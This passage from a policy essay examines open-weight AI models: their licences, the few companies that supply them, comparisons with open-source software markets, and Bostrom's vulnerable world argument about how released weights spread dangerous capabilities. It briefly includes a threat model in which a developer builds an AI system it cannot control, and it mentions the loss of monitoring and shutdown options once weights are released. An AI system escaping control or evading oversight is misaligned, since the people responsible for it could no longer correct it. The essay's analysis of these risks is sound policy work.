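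Licences also differ in when their conditions apply. Meta counts users once, in the month before release, so a start-up that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights to Llama 4. Moonshot's threshold applies to any 12-month period, so a small company hosting K3 could lose its permission by growing, and would then have to negotiate with Moonshot, its competitor.

Meta might also be able to change the terms after release by editing its use policy, which the Llama 4 licence incorporates by reference to a web page. A court would have to decide whether an edit binds people who already have the model. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since an algorithm sets the numbers. If it doesn't, a releaser's claims rest mainly on contract, and they are weaker against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

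Licence limits matter most to businesses that courts can reach. A cloud company will not sell a model without permission, so stricter licences bring back some of the customer lock-in that open weights had reduced. A foreign state or an opposition group trying to resist a dictator has little reason to fear a contract claim in California. Tighter licences harm them much less than an end to new releases.

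### How many decisions does the supply rest on?

When Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December, it compared eight open-weight models, including Ergo, with several closed ones (Amazon, 2026). One test used programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of Ergo's training. Ergo scored 65.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6, both above the 55.3 scored by GPT-5.5, a closed model from April. Inkling 2 Small and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.5. The other four, Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open, Beam and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, did not beat either. The best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.3.

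Amazon designed the test and was selling one of the models, so that model's first place needs confirmation. But Ergo and K3.1 Pro also lead the open models on an independently run test of office automation. The supply of strong open models therefore depends on about two companies, or four with a lower standard for "strong". Amazon left out DeepSeek and Alibaba, and including them might raise the count slightly. The count can also change quickly, since one of the two leaders had never published a model of its own before that week.

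These decisions aren't fully independent, because Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all answer to the Chinese government, which could stop their releases together. In one week of early December, Chinese developers accounted for 73% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter and American ones for 19%, according to a tracker cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. Among consumers, though, American models had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter. Beijing's intentions are unclear. In July, The AI Daily Brief linked to reports that President Xi Jinping had called for more open-source AI, and to another that his commerce ministry might be weighing tighter export controls.

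Chinese developers may also depend on the American companies they compete with. Anthropic says that three of them, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If that material contributed much to their models, better account checks at one American company could slow several open releasers. Alderson adds that training on another model's answers still requires a strong base model.

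The main download site, Hugging Face, also changed owners in September 2026, when it was bought by Nvidia, which already sold most of the chips and published its own Nemotron models. American law applied to Hugging Face before the sale, so the government's power over the site is much the same. But how easily people can find a model now depends on the commercial interests of a company that competes with other releasers and sells chips to most of them. Those interests currently favour open weights.

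If all of these companies stopped publishing, existing copies would still work but would fall further behind the frontier. At the doubling rate Mozilla estimates for task length, the leader's advantage in task length would grow from about 1.7 times to about 8 times after one year without releases and about 36 times after two. Users could narrow the gap by fine-tuning old models, but not indefinitely. Open weights therefore give lasting access to a particular level of capability, but they can help check a leader only while new models continue to be released.

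### Why companies publish, and when they stop

Giving away an expensive product makes commercial sense if it increases demand for something else the company sells, which economists call a complement. Amazon, for instance, sells Ergo through its cloud service, where the model runs on chips that Amazon designed. This motive lasts as long as the releaser earns enough from the other product. Wei Sun, an analyst quoted by UA.News, thinks open models may bring business to cloud and hardware companies but calls the lasting revenue uncertain. A releaser without its own cloud is in a worse position, because other companies earn the money from hosting its model. Moonshot's $20 million clause looks like an attempt to get some of that money back.

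Meta's reversals fit this explanation. In 2024 Zuckerberg could give Llama away because Meta didn't sell access to models. In April 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark to selected partners in a private preview, making it more closed than its paid rivals (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it hoped to publish later versions. It released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and an open version of Muse Spark on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta called the open Muse Spark the most capable American open-weight model so far. Less than seven weeks later, Ergo beat it on every coding test in Amazon's comparison.

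Other companies publish because they are behind. Open weights win them users and attention that a second-rate paid service would not. This motive weakens once they have caught up and customers are willing to pay. Alibaba increasingly offers its newest Qwen models first, or only, through its own service, and BestHub lists Qwen 3.6-Plus among those without published weights. Alderson described the trend before Meta returned to open weights, and feared that within a year most of the best open models might have no successors. He also said Beijing might order the Chinese developers to merge into one or two, as it had done with rail companies. Meta and Amazon have since shown that the trend can reverse, though DeepSeek was the only major releaser Alderson found that had loosened its terms.

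Political conviction is harder to separate from business. Zuckerberg still says that a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI. Mistral presents its models as European technology beyond the reach of American export controls, and the June cut-off made that pitch more persuasive, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Mistral raised $3.3 billion in September at a valuation of $24 billion. Customers who want independence from Washington may give it a more lasting reason to publish its models than a desire to catch up would.

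### Does free AI discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that open models will themselves discourage investment in new ones. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he wrote on X that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist" and, in the end, "deter further AI capex" (spending on things such as data centres) (quoted in cloudmagazin, 2026). He expected the state to end up supplying AI as "digital public infrastructure", which he called "full AI communism".

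His reasoning depends on how AI companies recover their costs. Ball wrote, in an essay that Willison (2026) excerpted in June, that developers have only a few months after a release to do so before their model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink. He was complaining about government delays to releases, but a free rival also shortens that period. If investors expect this every time, they will fund fewer large training runs, and eventually only governments will be willing to fund them.

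Some invented numbers show when this would happen. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and stays on sale for a year. It earns $600 million a month after running costs until a free model matches it, and $100 million a month after that. If the free model arrives after *L* months, the company's earnings in millions of dollars are

600*L* + 100(12 − *L*).

These cover the $3 billion only if *L* is at least 3.6 months. But if customers are loyal enough that the company still earns $250 million a month after a free model matches its own, it recovers its costs even if that model arrives immediately. The dispute is mostly about how much the company would earn after being matched.

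In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply on the blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) argues that the value would move elsewhere. Linux does much of what Windows and macOS do, and it became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. He also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers will pay more for the most capable models, free models that trail them are little threat, and if they won't, customers have decided that the extra capability isn't worth its price. This doesn't follow, because customers might value the frontier highly and still not pay enough to cover the cost of reaching it in the few months before a free model catches up. Inventors of medicines face the same problem, which is why patents exist.

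Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, also raised the example of Linux. Agrawal and Pieper (2026) report Ball's answer that frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software, and respond that the internet also required huge investments in cables and data centres. The comparison helps only partly, because the owner of a cable can charge everyone who uses it and the releaser of a model can't. *Open-source communism*, an essay by the blogger continuouswritting, compares weights to programming languages, which big companies fund to support the products built around them. Languages are much cheaper to make than frontier models, but the essay also predicts that customers will stay for the tools and integrations, which amounts to claiming that the second figure in the example is high.

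Spending so far gives Ball's prediction little support. OpenRouter reported that the number of paid tokens it handled rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while the average price fell by 83%. Total spending still rose 7.6-fold. UA.News notes that the data don't separate open models from closed ones. The data also don't cover profits, and investors might take several years to react.

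Stout thinks the stronger complaint against Chinese open models is dumping, or selling below cost to ruin competitors. But he doubts it would succeed, because a company that dumps has to raise its prices later, and he can't see how one that gives its weights away could do that. Moonshot's licence for K3, published four days after he wrote, suggests that a releaser can do it by attracting users with generous terms and then charging large hosts for the next version.

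Such licences might also answer Ball's argument. Building Our Future's *Build an American Third-Path for AI* recommends making model weights widely available, but with commercial licences and staged release. Hosts would then help pay for training, and individual users would keep a copy that nobody can revoke, but competition among hosts would be weaker.

Ball's prediction has mixed implications for lock-in. Slower investment would reduce the chance that one company suddenly pulls far ahead, which is what Davidson and colleagues fear most. But if governments became the only source of frontier AI, each would control both its country's strongest systems and its army.

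### Could public models take over?

Some developers already publish much more than weights, for reasons that don't depend on selling anything. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four groups that also release training data and code: EleutherAI with Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with OLMo, Hugging Face with SmolLM, and the Marin project. Nvidia releases a good part of Nemotron's data but not all. Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code.

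Publishing the training data and code along with the weights is especially useful if a releaser stops, because another group with enough compute can then train a successor. A group with only the weights would have to redo most of the work.

The main weakness of fully open models is their size. The largest version of Apertus released in September 2025 had 70 billion parameters and the largest OLMo model released that November had 32 billion, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Apertus and OLMo are small enough to run on a single AI chip, and even the best open models of that size are well behind the frontier. Apertus and OLMo are probably further behind, because their developers have less compute than Alibaba or Google and use only data they can publish. A public model at this level would let a hospital or ministry keep working after a cut-off but would be little use in a contest with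 a company at the frontier.

Public money has also gone mostly to training. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) says that large models need continuous access to chips, which a small number of hosting companies provide, and that there is little research funding for running them. As a result, many open models "remain inert for most users". A government that wanted a public alternative would have to pay to run models as well as to produce them. Canada's 2026 AI strategy combines support for open-source AI, as an alternative to a few proprietary systems, with investment in domestic compute, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

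Publicly funded models don't depend on a company staying interested, but the government funding them could lose interest or start restricting who may use them. Published weights protect users against such restrictions, but only for versions already released. Several countries funding separate models would offer more protection than one, because a new government could end only its own country's releases.

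## Did open-source software keep platforms and clouds from concentrating?

Supporters of open weights often answer worries about the future supply of models by pointing to open-source software, which has prospered for decades although anyone can copy it. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an op-ed he co-wrote days after the June order against Anthropic, Xu credits the Linux operating system with breaking the Windows monopoly, and Android with producing many competing smartphones before Apple's iPhone could control the market. He says AI does not change any of this.

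Open-source software has weakened some dominant companies, but other companies have come to dominate neighbouring markets while giving the software away.

### Linux and the cloud

Linus Torvalds began the Linux operating system in 1991 and published its source code. In the 1990s, companies that needed servers usually bought machines with a proprietary version of Unix from makers such as Sun or IBM, or paid Microsoft for Windows. Linux cost nothing and ran on ordinary hardware. Xu writes that it now runs more than 90% of the world's cloud computing infrastructure.

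No single company took control of Linux. Intel and AMD compete to sell processors, but both write the parts of Linux that support their own chips, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) describe in *Open-Access AI*. Everyone who uses Linux benefits from that work.

The market for renting Linux servers is concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon received 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share of 61% has barely changed since 2023, while quarterly spending has more than doubled, from $68 billion to $167.7 billion. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives combined shares of 61%, 62% and 63% for the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The three companies have a larger share of the public cloud, which excludes systems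 that a provider runs for a single customer. That share was 67% in early 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026).

Cloud companies' market shares do change. Amazon lost three percentage points of market share in the year to September 2026, and Google gained three. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that Anthropic, with 2%, and SpaceX's AI business, with 3%, had entered the top ten. Linux is free to any newcomer, but few have the billions of dollars that these companies spend on AI chips.

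Linux leaves cloud customers freer to switch providers than they would otherwise be, because a program that runs on Linux at Amazon will usually run on Linux at Google. Customers still get locked in because they depend on the databases and other services that each provider builds on top, and because moving large amounts of data is expensive. Nobody can know how the market would have developed without Linux, but Microsoft might have collected a fee on most of the world's servers and run a leading cloud as well, which would have been worse.

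### Android's open code and closed apps

Google bought the original developer of Android in 2005 and publishes the source code of new versions, which anyone can download and change. By 2018 about 80% of the world's smart mobile devices ran Android, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), which announced a €4.34 billion fine against Google.

Android's published code covered only a phone's basic functions. Google kept its own apps closed, including the Play Store, which accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices. Manufacturers told the European Commission that the Play Store was a "must-have". To get it, a manufacturer also had to install Google's search app and Chrome browser, and promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. Amazon had the legal right to use the code and the engineers to build an unapproved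 version, Fire OS, but the Commission found that Google's terms kept a number of large manufacturers from selling devices that used it.

Google earned its money from search, and the contracts protected that business. In 2016 more than 95% of searches on Android devices, which came with Google's search app, went through Google. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, the figure was below 25%. Buyers of the two kinds of phone may have differed in other ways, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Google argued that incompatible versions would fragment Android. The Commission replied that Google could have set technical requirements for phones that carried its own apps without banning other versions.

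In 2022 a lower EU court struck out the part of the decision on payments to manufacturers and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026, thirteen years after the original complaint in 2013, the EU Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal. It confirmed in *Google Android* (2026) that the ban on unapproved versions was liable to strengthen Google's dominance. Google replied that it had changed its contracts after the 2018 decision, according to Business Standard's *Google loses EU top court battle over $4.7 bn Android antitrust fine*. In the United States, a court banned some of Google's exclusive contracts in September 2025 but refused to make it sell Chrome or Android, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

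Open-source code gave the Chinese manufacturer Huawei only limited protection when the US government put it on the Entity List in 2019. Google could no longer license its apps for Huawei's new phones. Huawei kept the open Android code, which nobody could take back, but customers outside China did not want phones without the Play Store, and Huawei's sales there collapsed. It had to build its own app store and eventually its own operating system.

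Google has also cut its releases of Android's source code from four a year to two, according to Android Authority. *Google Shifts the Android Open Source Project to Twice-Yearly* adds that Google develops Android in private. RedMonk sees something similar in AI, where the delay between announcing an open-weight model and publishing its weights seems to be growing. Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days, while American ones have often taken a hundred or more.

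### Firefox and Chromium

Open source at first succeeded in browsers. Netscape, which was losing badly to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, published its browser's source code in 1998, and the Mozilla project eventually turned it into Firefox. Firefox peaked at 31.8% of the market in November 2009, according to Backlinko.

Google had released Chrome the year before. Most of Chrome's code comes from Chromium, an open-source project that Google controls. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) puts Chrome at 68.6% of human web traffic in the third quarter of 2026, Apple's Safari at 17.8% and Microsoft's Edge at 6.9%. Edge, Opera and Samsung's browser also use Chromium, so browsers built on Google's project account for at least three quarters of that traffic. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) puts Firefox at about 3.7%. Backlinko's figures come from a different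 counter, so the size of Firefox's fall is approximate.

Open code did let companies break away from one another. Apple built its browser engine, the part that turns a web page's code into what the user sees, from an engine that volunteers had written. Google used Apple's engine for Chrome, then split off its own version in 2013. Microsoft could split from Google in the same way, but it would have to match every change Google makes, because web developers build their sites to work in Chrome. Nobel and colleagues write that Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, has given Google outsized control over how the web develops, although anyone may copy it.

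### Forks

A fork is a copy of a program that is developed separately from the original. People usually improve an open-source program by sending its maintainers a proposed change, which the maintainers can accept or reject. People fork a program when they no longer trust the maintainers or the company that employs them. They copy the last version released under a licence they accept, rename it, and take over fixing and improving it.

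Anyone can copy an open-source program for free, but maintaining the copy is expensive. Suppose a fork needs 20 engineers, who cost $6 million a year in total. A cloud company that earns $300 million a year from hosting the program will pay for them. A hospital that would owe $100,000 a year under a new licence will not do so alone, though sixty such customers could break even by sharing the cost. Forks of complicated programs therefore tend to come from very large companies or from coalitions.

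Three disputes between 2021 and 2025 followed this pattern. In each, a company that had built a popular open-source program restricted its licence so that competitors could not freely sell products or services based on it.

| Program and owner | New restriction | Fork | Who paid for the fork | What the owner did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, a search program (Elastic) | 2021 | OpenSearch | Amazon | Added an open-source licence again in 2024 |
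| Terraform, which sets up cloud servers (HashiCorp) | 2023 | OpenTofu | Smaller companies whose products relied on Terraform | Kept the restriction; IBM bought HashiCorp in 2025 |
| Redis, a fast data store (Redis) | 2024 | Valkey | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others | Added an open-source licence again in 2025 |

Elastic and Redis restricted their licences to stop cloud companies from selling their software without paying for it. Once Amazon and Google had their own forks, the restrictions no longer put pressure on them, but still annoyed the outside programmers whose goodwill Elastic and Redis needed. Elastic and Redis then chose the AGPL, a licence that cloud companies tend to avoid. It requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications.

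The forks protected users well. Nobody had to stop using the software, and two of the three owners backed down. OpenTofu is the most encouraging case for people who fear concentration, because fairly small companies pooled their engineers to do what none could have done alone. But after the other two disputes, Amazon and Google controlled their own supply of the software and held the same position in the cloud market as before.

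### Power moves to whatever stays scarce

RedMonk points out that makers of early mainframe computers shared their operating systems' source code freely because they were selling the machines. Openness in one layer helps customers only as much as competition in the next layer allows. Suppose a customer will pay up to 100 for a working server and the operating system costs 30. The hardware owner can then charge at most 70. If the operating system becomes free, a hardware owner with no rivals can raise its price to 100 and keep the whole saving, whereas competition among several owners would hold the price near cost and leave the saving with the customer.

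The companies that gained from open software controlled something else that was scarce. Cloud companies own data centres, which remain expensive however cheap the operating system is. On phones, the scarce thing was an app store that users and developers already relied on. Google didn't need to own the browser code exclusively, because it could put Chrome on most of the world's phones.

Openness did not necessarily cause the concentration. Large data centres are cheaper to run per server than small ones, and app stores attract developers because they have users, so the cloud and app store markets would probably have concentrated anyway. The history of open-source software contradicts only the claim that opening one layer is enough to keep power dispersed, and it supports the weaker claim that users of the open layer can leave whoever runs it.

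AI already shows signs of the same shift. In 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson was asked why the company supported Llama, a rival to its partner OpenAI's models, and said that a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the cloud platform that developers turn to for AI. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites this remark. It also cites civil-liberties groups who warn that no rule requires the big cloud companies to host open models, and that they could favour their own models. NTIA expects open weights to increase competition among products that use AI but to have little effect on the developers of the most advanced models.

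Market power of this kind is far from lock-in, because Amazon and Google are still subject to the courts, and Google had to change its contracts. But a remedy that takes thirteen years would do little against a company whose advantage doubled every few months.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Someone who forks a program has everything its developers had, while someone who downloads weights has only the finished model, which they can run and adjust. Nobel and colleagues compare working back from the weights to recovering the ingredients and recipe from a cake. Apple could build the core of macOS from older open-source systems because it had their source code. An engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data.

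The difference also affects how improvements accumulate. Intel's work on Linux goes back into the version that everyone uses. A company that fine-tunes an open model usually keeps the result or publishes it as a separate model, and has to repeat the work when the original developer releases a new version. NTIA notes that developers of open models generally don't see how people use them, and so miss the feedback that developers of closed models collect from conversations.

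Training costs also recur in a way that programming costs don't. A fork of Linux today would start with 35 years of accumulated work, nearly all of it still useful. A copy of a model soon falls behind, though, and its successor may need an entirely new training run. A thousand volunteers can each write a small piece of Linux in the evenings, but they can't easily divide up a large training run, because its chips have to exchange results constantly. A cloud company that dislikes Moonshot's terms for K3 can keep hosting K2 under the older licence, but it can't turn K2 into K3 just by hiring 20 engineers.

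Flaws are also harder to repair in open-weight models than in open-source software. Nobody can force an update on a copy of Linux or of a model. But when someone finds a security flaw in Linux, any competent programmer can look for the faulty lines and write a correction, and most users receive it automatically within days. The cause of a flaw in a model may lie in trillions of words of training data that outsiders have never seen. Outsiders can try to train the behaviour away or block it with a filter, but Nobel and colleagues think they will often have to ask the original developer for a proper solution, as customers of a closed model do.

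### Can fine-tuning and distillation replace forking?

A defender of the analogy can reply that people can take a model in a new direction without rebuilding it from scratch. Fine-tuning is cheap, and distillation goes further, because a model trained on an open model's answers can have a different design and a different licence. Although the weights can't be converted to a new design, people can use them to generate training data for a model that has one. This weakens the claim by Nobel and colleagues that nobody can move to a new design with only the weights.

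The best example came in January 2025, three months after Nobel and colleagues published their essay. DeepSeek fine-tuned open models from Alibaba and Meta on answers from its own model, R1, and published versions that solved mathematical problems far better than the originals. It didn't need Alibaba's or Meta's training data. The improvement was much larger than the small adjustments Nobel and colleagues had in mind.

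Distillation even gives developers a way out of lock-in that software users never had. They can copy some of a closed model's ability from its answers, whereas nobody could reproduce Windows from what it displayed on screen. Closed developers forbid distillation in their terms of service, and RedMonk notes that they rely on those terms because copyright gives them little help.

However, all of these methods need a model that is already good at the task. DeepSeek could improve other companies' models because it had trained R1. In RedMonk's examples, companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, as Google did to make Gemma from Gemini and Anthropic did to make Haiku from Opus. A group that loses its supplier can use distillation and fine-tuning to adapt the best open model it has, move it to cheaper hardware or escape an awkward licence. To produce the next generation of models,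 it would still need its own large training runs or continued access to someone else's stronger model.

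## Why would universal access to dangerous capabilities close off options?

People who copy an open-weight model can retrain it, run it where they like and pass it on. This freedom helps a hospital that has lost its supplier, but it would also help someone who wanted to start a pandemic. Opponents of release fear proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to people who could not have reached it before. Society would then have fewer ways to respond than it had while the model was closed. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known general argument that some inventions would be ruinous once everybody had them, though it covers technology as a whole and doesn't discuss model weights.

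### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. A drawn ball can't be put back, because nobody can un-invent something.

Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear bombs are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the example, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly keep this secret, since persuading other physicists to stop publishing would mean telling them why. A government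 could close physics departments, but the banned physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people who hid them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, societies collapse into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

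The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom blames three features of the present world, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition":

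- States can't watch people closely enough to stop every serious crime before it happens, even crimes that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Most look after themselves, but a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

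He sorts the dangers into four types. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Type | How the damage comes about | His example | A similar case with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So many people can do great harm that some of them will | Easy nuclear bombs | Anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pandemic virus |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by doing great harm | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Developers launch unsafe systems for fear of losing a race |
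| 2b | Very many actors gain by each doing a little harm | Much worse global warming | Many developers each publish a model that adds a little risk |
| 0 | Well-meaning people cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A developer builds a system that it can't control |

Publishing weights matters most for Type 1, because it increases the number of people who hold a capability.

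### Why a tiny share of people is enough

Suppose *N* people can use a capability, a share *s* of them would try to cause a catastrophe, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. The expected number of catastrophes is *N* × *s* × *q*. If people act independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *sq*)^*N*.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. The table uses one in a million, which is a guess.

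| People with access | Willing to attack | Chance of a catastrophe if every attempt succeeds | Chance if 1 attempt in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 on average | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost certain | 63% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | almost certain | almost certain |

Society can rely on most people being decent when a thousand people have access to a dangerous capability, but not when billions do, unless attempts to misuse it nearly always fail. A developer that vets its thousand users would lower the risk further.

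The number of successful attacks it would take to devastate civilisation depends on the weapon. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Education or mental health care might make fewer people want to attack, but he expects this to help surprisingly little. Suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, out of a range of six, so the chance of devastation falls by about 5 percentage points. Cutting access from 100 million people to a thousand lowers the number of potential attackers by five powers of ten.

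### From bombs to weights

Published weights fit all three features of the semi-anarchic condition. They run on private machines where nobody can see the user's requests, a release in one country reaches every other, and people can download the file anonymously. A closed service makes some of the missing policing possible for one tool, because the developer can read requests and ban accounts without spying on anyone's home. Bostrom recommends a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored firms would make DNA to order and nobody would sell DNA-making machines to the general public.

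Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made a detailed argument of this kind about AI in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had done much more good than harm in most software and AI, and that existing models probably did not pose the most extreme dangers. But they expected some models in the near future to be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to release once society had better defences.

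Their qualifier "at least initially" makes this an argument about option value. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, assigns a one-time cost to open release because nobody can recall the weights, though the size of that cost is an assumption.

Developers that release open-weight models have begun to accept parts of the argument. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written for the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, recommends suspending the release of any model that crosses certain danger thresholds, and setting those thresholds lower for open models than for closed ones. The thresholds depend partly on how much harm society can absorb at the time. The recommendation carries some weight because Z.ai would have to delay its own products, although Z.ai helped write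 the rule and may also benefit from it.

Tse and colleagues also expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of compute and skill. That would lower the risk by putting *N* far below 8 billion. But one such group could strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, and people with fewer resources could then use it.

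Scarce chips also hinder an attacker less than they hinder a rival of the leading company, because the rival needs enormous numbers of AI workers, while an attacker may need only a few good answers. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and between 0.2 and 6 cents to answer a 750-word prompt. An attacker willing to wait might be able to use an old server that runs Kimi K3 slowly.

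### The options that end at release

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a developer that keeps a model's weights can update the filters, cut off users, monitor use or shut the model down. Publishing the weights removes all of these options, along with the chance of a coordinated pause.

- Nobody can recall the model. Open weights come with "no undo button", in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026).
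- Nobody can make users accept a correction. Users often neglect updates to ordinary software too, but those usually improve it. Seger and colleagues observe that a safety fix often removes an ability from a model, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version.
- The developer can't watch use, so it can't spot a pattern of abuse or trace an attack back to the person responsible.
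- The developer can't limit access. A release reaches hobbyists, criminals and foreign armies together, so it can't start with a trusted few.
- Developers can't slow down together. If several companies find the same danger in their closed models, they can suspend those models while they study it. Once one company has published its weights, other people can go on using and improving them during the pause.

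Z.ai kept these options open for a while with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then offered it as a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The last option is fragile even before release, because a joint pause holds only if the least cautious developer keeps to it. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors can each take a step alone, the chance that at least one does so approaches certainty as their number grows, even if most think it unwise. If each of four developers had an independent 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would publish it would be 34%, and with ten developers it would be 65%. Having many developers releasing models independently protects the supply of open models, but also makes it more likely that one of them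 will misjudge a risk.

### Does a black ball exist?

Nobody knows whether Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Bostrom says only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure that it is false. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that he has seen no data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He adds that extreme, unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy.

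This is a good reason not to treat the hypothesis as established, but a weaker reason to dismiss it, because a black ball would break the trend and earlier inventions give little information about the next one. No data series shows AI-enabled rulers becoming impossible to remove either, so someone who ignores pandemics made with AI for lack of precedent should also doubt permanent dictatorship.

*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that open-weight models have not yet caused widespread catastrophic misuse, but warns against taking this as proof of safety. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

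Because tests can't prove a model safe, developers risk either releasing a dangerous model or withholding a safe one. If they withheld every model they couldn't prove safe, they would withhold them all. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a less sweeping rule to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he feared that publishing ever more powerful models "in perpetuity" could create an unstable world that nobody could control, but he wanted developers to open every model that didn't carry such risks.

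### Does withholding only delay discovery?

The easy-bomb story suggests that secrecy fails, and Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. The United States was the only country with the real atomic bomb for just four years, and he thinks the Soviet Union would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Model weights can also leak. Seger and colleagues note that Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and that the weights were public a week later.

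A physics student working alone could rediscover a trick with glass and metal, but reproducing a withheld frontier model takes a very expensive training run. The cost of training an equally good model does fall quickly. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, by one estimate that Seger and colleagues cite, and by September 2022 about $450,000 would have been enough for a model as powerful. Withholding a model therefore delays access to its capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on what other developers publish.

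Suppose a capability brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each month until a vaccine or other defence is ready. Delaying the capability by four months then avoids about 4 percentage points of risk, provided that work on the defence continues during the delay. Scientists may object that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. Bostrom also replies that if that were completely true, their own work would make no difference and would be a waste of money. This reply works less well against a developer releasing a model, who can win customers even if the model adds nothing to what attackers already have.

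Restrictions can also push users elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access on its own shifts the danger to channels that governments can see and control less well, such as foreign services and compressed copies of models. This is a serious problem for a ban in one country. It would matter less if the main producing countries acted together, but the semi-anarchic world lacks such cooperation.

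### Remedies that concentrate power

Bostrom thinks that protecting the world from every kind of black ball would require both far better policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI systems watch the recordings, and officials can send police or a drone to anyone who acts suspiciously. It would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. In principle, one superpower could provide the global governance by becoming so dominant that it could impose its will on all the others.

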